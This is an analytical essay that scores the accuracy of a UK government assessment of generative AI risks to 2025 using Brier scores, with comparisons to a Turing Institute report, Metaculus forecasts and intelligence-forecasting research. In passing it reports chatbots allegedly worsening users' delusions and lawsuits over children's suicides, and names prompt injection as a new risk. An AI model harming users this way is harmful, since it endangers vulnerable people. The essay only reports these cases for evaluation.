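|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 0.0006 | 0.9506 |
| Highly likely | 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| Likely | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |
| Unlikely | 30% | 0.4900 | 0.0900 |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 0.7225 | 0.0225 |

Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive. One wrong "almost certain" costs more than ten correct uses of "unlikely".

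A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, which a single event cannot test. Fully automated hacking did not arrive, but that was the more probable result whether its true chance was 5% or 45%. The assessment used "unlikely" (about a 30% chance) only twice, which is too few to show whether 30% was about right. As a rough check on all 15 judgements, the midpoints of their probability ranges add up to 11, so about 11 of the events should have happened if the forecasts were well calibrated, and 12 did.

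### The scorecard

| Judgement | Midpoint | Happened by the end of 2025? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanticipated threats or risks emerge | 97.5% | Yes | 0.0006 |
| Less sophisticated actors find it easier to mount attacks once beyond them | 97.5% | Yes | 0.0006 |
| Developers release larger and better language models | 97.5% | Yes | 0.0006 |
| Open-weight models improve | 97.5% | Yes | 0.0006 |
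| Physical supply chains remain an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks | 97.5% | Yes | 0.0006 |
| Generative AI acts as a "force multiplier" for risks | 97.5% | Yes | 0.0006 |
| The race to build the best models intensifies | 97.5% | Yes | 0.0006 |
| Criminal use makes many offences more frequent and sophisticated | 85% | Probably | 0.0225 |
| Governments lack full insight into private-sector progress | 85% | Yes | 0.0225 |
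| Political activists and lone actors use generative AI for their own ends | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Physical risks rise as AI enters physical systems | 65% | Probably | 0.1225 |
| Generative AI speeds up some converging technologies | 45% | Yes, on a loose reading | 0.3025 |
| The pace of development slows | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
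| Open-weight models overtake leading commercial ones | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| **Average** | | | **0.053** |

The drafters put the judgements in the right order, since everything they rated at 45% or more happened and nothing they rated lower did. Their only forecast on the wrong side of 50% was the one about converging technologies, which accounts for more than a third of the total score. They rated it at 45%, which leans slightly towards "no", so they would have scored better on it if AI had not sped anything up.

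Using the midpoint of each probability band makes little difference to the overall result. The average would be 0.035 if every probability were at the end of its band that best fitted the outcome, and 0.077 if every probability were at the end that fitted worst.

Luck may have helped. If the midpoints were exactly right, some of the less likely outcomes should have occurred, and the expected average score would be about 0.11. The actual score is half that, so the drafters were either lucky or more cautious than they needed to be. Leaving aside converging technologies, the chance that all 14 other judgements would come out on the favoured side was about 11%, assuming they were independent, which is low but doesn't rule out luck.

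### Which verdicts matter most?

| Way of counting | Judgements | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Main scorecard | 15 | 0.053 |
| Hacking counts as fully automated | 15 | 0.080 |
| Open-weight models count as having overtaken commercial ones | 15 | 0.100 |
| Both "probably" verdicts count as wrong | 15 | 0.120 |
| Without the seven "almost certain" judgements | 8 | 0.099 |
| Only the four judgements at or below 50% | 4 | 0.126 |
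| Those four, with hacking fully automated | 4 | 0.226 |

Counting laboratory results in 2025 as full automation would raise that judgement's score from 0.09 to 0.49. The overall average would still be good, at 0.080, but the average for the four judgements at or below 50% would rise to 0.226, barely better than answering 50% every time. Those four are the best test of the drafters' skill because they named a development and a date, and their average depends heavily on what "fully automate" means.

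With 1 January 2025 as the deadline for every judgement, the average improves slightly, to 0.043. Only 13 judgements can be scored at that date, because the effect on crime and on physical risk was still unclear. The score improves because it was doubtful at that point that AI had sped up any converging technology.

### The judgements that cannot be resolved

Four banded judgements are missing from the scorecard. There is too little data on criminals to tell whether they adopted AI at the same rate as the public (85%). The other three would be hard to resolve even with perfect data.

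The assessment judged it highly likely that regulation was failing to anticipate future developments, but every law anticipates some developments and misses others, and the assessment did not say how much regulation had to miss to count as failing. It also judged that the risks would likely compound one another. Data that hackers steal can help fraudsters, but that was true before generative AI, and it is not clear what would have proved the judgement wrong.

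The last of the four is that added risk from converging technologies would likely be felt "beyond 2025". It has no end date, so it can never be proved wrong. In *Assessing Assessments*, Hetherington and Dear, two members of the British armed forces, found a similar fault in the country's terrorism threat level. "Severe" means that an attack is highly likely, but the public definition doesn't say over what period. If the period were a day, Britain would have faced at least a 75% chance of an attack every day for years, which is absurd.

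Leaving out these four judgements does not make the forecasts look much more accurate. Mandel and Barnes checked their own results by giving unknown outcomes a value of 0.5, halfway between happening and not happening. Doing the same for the four judgements gives an average of 0.057 for all 19.

### How hard were the forecasts?

Most of the forecasts were easy, like the prediction that companies would release larger language models. The seven "almost certain" judgements make up almost half of the forecasts but less than 1% of the total score, so they pull the average score down sharply. Without them, the average is 0.099.

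Someone who assumed that every existing trend would continue, and gave that a 90% chance each time, would have scored 0.01, which is better than the drafters did. They would have predicted, for example, that AI would keep improving fast, open-weight models would stay behind and hackers would still be needed. The comparison is a little unfair, because it is easier to identify the right trend afterwards. This rule also fails at turning points, which are what a government most needs to know about. None of these 15 judgements involved a clear turning point, so the score is little evidence of whether the drafters could have spotted one.

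The judgement on pace deserves more credit than the others, because many skilled forecasters were underestimating AI at the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Progress on a set of maths problems far exceeded most forecasters' expectations. Machine-learning researchers had adjusted by the second year, but superforecasters kept guessing too low.

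The 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute had a similar result. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance, and experts 21.4%, to the score that AI later achieved on the same kind of maths problems. Across the four measures of AI progress, Brier scores would be about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, much worse than always answering 50%. The drafters scored 0.09 on the pace of development, but they only had to get the direction right, while the tournament's forecasters had to predict specific levels.

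### Did AI amplify old risks more than it created new ones?

The assessment's main comparison was that generative AI was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones" by 2025. This judgement has no probability band, so it can't be scored, but it was correct on either date. Most of the documented harm took familiar forms, such as fraud, hacking and child sexual abuse images. The best candidates for new risks were prompt injection and the harm some people suffered in their relationships with chatbots, but both had far fewer documented cases.

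That comparison favours old risks, though, because a new kind of harm can go unrecorded for years when nobody has a category for it. Police forces and banks already count frauds, whether or not the criminal used AI, but no agency was set up to count people whose delusions worsened after long talks with a chatbot.

The answer also depends on how broad the categories are. A realistic AI-made abuse video can be classed as a new kind of product or as an old kind of crime, and prompt injection as a new risk or as another way to break into a computer. If the categories are broad enough, almost nothing is "wholly new", so the judgement could hardly have been wrong. It was still useful advice, because it meant ministers could mostly strengthen the police units, banks and security teams that already dealt with these problems.

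### Did digital risks come first?

The assessment also rated digital risks as the most likely and the highest in impact to 2025. Among its three domains, this was correct, because AI-assisted crime and espionage did more documented damage than political fakes or failures of physical systems.

The ranking was easier to get right than it looks because the digital domain was so broad. In the summary, that domain includes fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images as well as cyber-attacks. If it had covered only hacking, fraud alone might have ranked first. The assessment also gave no common unit for impact, and there is no obvious way to weigh a stolen pound against a misled voter or an abused child.

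Some of the most serious alleged harm falls outside the assessment's three domains. American families have sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides, for example. The assessment's definition of safety includes the "wellbeing and autonomy" of the population, so those deaths would count as a safety matter if chatbots contributed to them.

In the same list, the UK Government said that political risks would become "as significant as digital risks", which was probably wrong. The sentence uses "will" without a probability. If that were read literally as 100%, the claim would get the worst possible score, 1, and adding it to the other 15 would more than double the average, to 0.11. The drafters avoided this penalty by leaving out a probability, so scoring only banded judgements rewards vagueness.

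### The Alan Turing Institute's report of December 2023

The closest comparison is *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), which the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre published less than two months after the assessment. It drew on interviews and focus groups with about 50 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. The report sorted malicious uses into the same three domains and reached the same main conclusion, that AI mostly amplifies existing risks. This agreement was probably not independent confirmation, because officials were among those interviewed and both teams were reading much the same research.

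The Turing report was more accurate about disinformation. Interviewees mentioned this risk more than any other, and the researchers thought AI could be a "force multiplier" for it. But the researchers also reported doubts that AI would transform influence campaigns. One government interviewee said AI does not help with the hard part, getting material in front of the right people. Studies of the 2024 elections later supported this view.

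Janjeva and colleagues also raised some points that the assessment left out. They discussed hostile states and warned that AI agents might soon let criminals automate fraud attempts. They asked the Home Office to clarify the legal status of AI models trained on child sexual abuse images, a gap that ministers began to address in 2025. Many of their interviewees worried more about careless adoption of AI than about malicious use. Given the growth in AI-assisted crime, this was too strong as a general ranking, but it was a good guide to the weaknesses of AI systems themselves, where misplaced trust did more documented harm than attackers did.

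The drafters did better than Janjeva and colleagues in one respect, by committing themselves to probabilities. Janjeva and colleagues wrote that AI would be "unlikely" to replicate the human side of radicalisation "soon", but gave no percentage or date. Their report is longer and more perceptive than the assessment, but almost none of it can be scored. It also cites a leaked 2023 Google document which claimed that open-source AI would outcompete Google and OpenAI. Anyone who believed that claim would have done much worse than the drafters did with their 10–20%.

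### Public forecasts on similar questions

The forecasting site Metaculus had a question much like the one about open-weight models. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) opened for predictions on 10 October 2023, two weeks before the assessment came out. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a snapshot from late 2024 that gives 15% for 1 January 2025, the midpoint of the assessment's "highly unlikely" range.

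Metaculus then resolved the question as "yes" for that date. The drafters may still have been right, because a model can be at the frontier without leading it, and the best open-weight model on 1 January 2025 was still almost four months behind the best closed one. But the wording matters a great deal, since the same 15% forecast scores 0.02 on one question and 0.72 on the other. Metaculus later annulled the question for 2026, so even carefully written forecasting questions can prove impossible to resolve.

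Another Metaculus question shows how a forecast about hacking could be more precise. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked in May 2023 whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyber-attack before 2025. Forecasters gave it a chance of about 1%, and it did not happen. The question specifies a country group, a cost and a date, so it leaves much less room for argument than "fully automate computer hacking". However, it covers only the most extreme outcome, and giving a 1% chance to something that then doesn't happen is little evidence of forecasting skill.

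Forecasters later found AI's hacking ability harder to predict than most other subjects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 20 percentage points too low. Some participants had expected the challenges to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. The drafters may have been wise to give full automation a 25–35% chance, even though it did not happen.

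On a set of questions about AI, Metaculus forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.207, about four times the drafters' figure. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean they were worse forecasters than the drafters, because people tend to ask a forecasting site about things that are in doubt, while the assessment included easier predictions, such as that open-weight models would improve.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

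The best evidence comes from Mandel and Barnes, who scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074 and explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political forecasters in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock. The analysts had to defend their judgements to managers and other experts, which may have made them more careful.

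The difference between the drafters' score of 0.053 and the Canadian score of 0.074 (lower is better) means little, because the drafters' score is based on 15 judgements and the Canadian one on 1,514. Changing the verdict on automated hacking alone would push the drafters' score above the Canadian one. About a fifth of the judgements in each set had no clear outcome.

Vague language was more of a problem in the assessment than in the Canadian forecasts. About 16% of the Canadian forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. When Mandel and Barnes counted these as 50%, the average score rose from 0.074 to 0.097. In the assessment, eight of the main statements use "can", "could", "may" or "has the potential". Counting these as 50% would raise the drafters' average from 0.053 to 0.12.

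The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as they were right more often than their probabilities implied, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, for example from 75% to 90%, cut the average gap between forecasts and results from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They warned other organisations not to copy this without first studying their own records. The drafters' results also suggest underconfidence, but 15 judgements are far too few to justify a correction.

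Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and again found that the forecasts were highly accurate but underconfident. They also found that forecasts became substantially less accurate when readers interpreted the probability words for themselves. The score in the table therefore measures the forecasts as the drafters meant them, not as a minister might have understood them without looking at the yardstick.

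Hetherington and Dear also cite American research, however, in which outside forecasters with no access to secret material were 30% more accurate than professional analysts who had it. They suggest the Canadians did better partly because they were forecasting over shorter periods. The UK assessment covered a period of up to 26 months, longer than almost all of the Canadian forecasts.

### What do verbal bands cost?

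An analyst who thinks an event has a 27% chance and one who thinks it has a 34% chance must both write "unlikely". Friedman and colleagues measured how much such rounding reduces accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world politics between 2011 and 2015. The researchers took the forecasters' exact percentages, moved each to the midpoint of a band, and scored it again.

| Scale | Average increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Average increase, superforecasters |
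|---|---|---|
| Seven terms, current American scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels of confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two categories, likely or not | 31.4% | 562% |

Most forecasters lose very little accuracy when they are limited to the yardstick's seven terms, which is a reasonable defence of it. The best forecasters lose more because they can tell a 1% chance from a 4% one, and the scale puts both in the same band. Their percentage losses look dramatic partly because their error scores were already so low that a small absolute change is a large relative one.

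The research is a limited guide to the assessment. Its forecasts were for about 76 days ahead on average, and fine distinctions in probability may be less useful over two years. The British scale also has gaps between its bands, unlike the American one. But the assessment lost the most precision through statements with no probability band, which even the crudest scale would have improved.

Vague wording can mislead readers more than any rounding of the odds. Friedman and colleagues recount that in 1961 America's military chiefs privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, which is "unlikely" on today's British scale. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he took that to mean the odds were good.

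### Official reviews

The UK Government's web page for the assessment contains no review of its accuracy, and the update of April 2025 did not add one.

Mandel and Irwin found that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, and so do not know how good they are or which mistakes they tend to make. Hetherington and Dear, writing in about 2016, described the same problem in British military intelligence, where no system recorded how often an analyst or team was right, and training exercises rewarded confident delivery more than accuracy. They recommended a continuous review led by outsiders such as academics.

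Such a review would have to account for warnings that prove wrong because people heeded them. If a commander acts on a prediction and prevents an attack, the analyst may appear to have made a mistake. Hetherington and Dear therefore proposed recording whether anyone acted on each prediction. The same problem could affect the assessment's judgements on crime, since banks' warnings to customers probably helped to reduce impersonation scams. A reviewer inside government could ask departments what they did after reading the assessment, which outsiders cannot learn from the outcomes alone.
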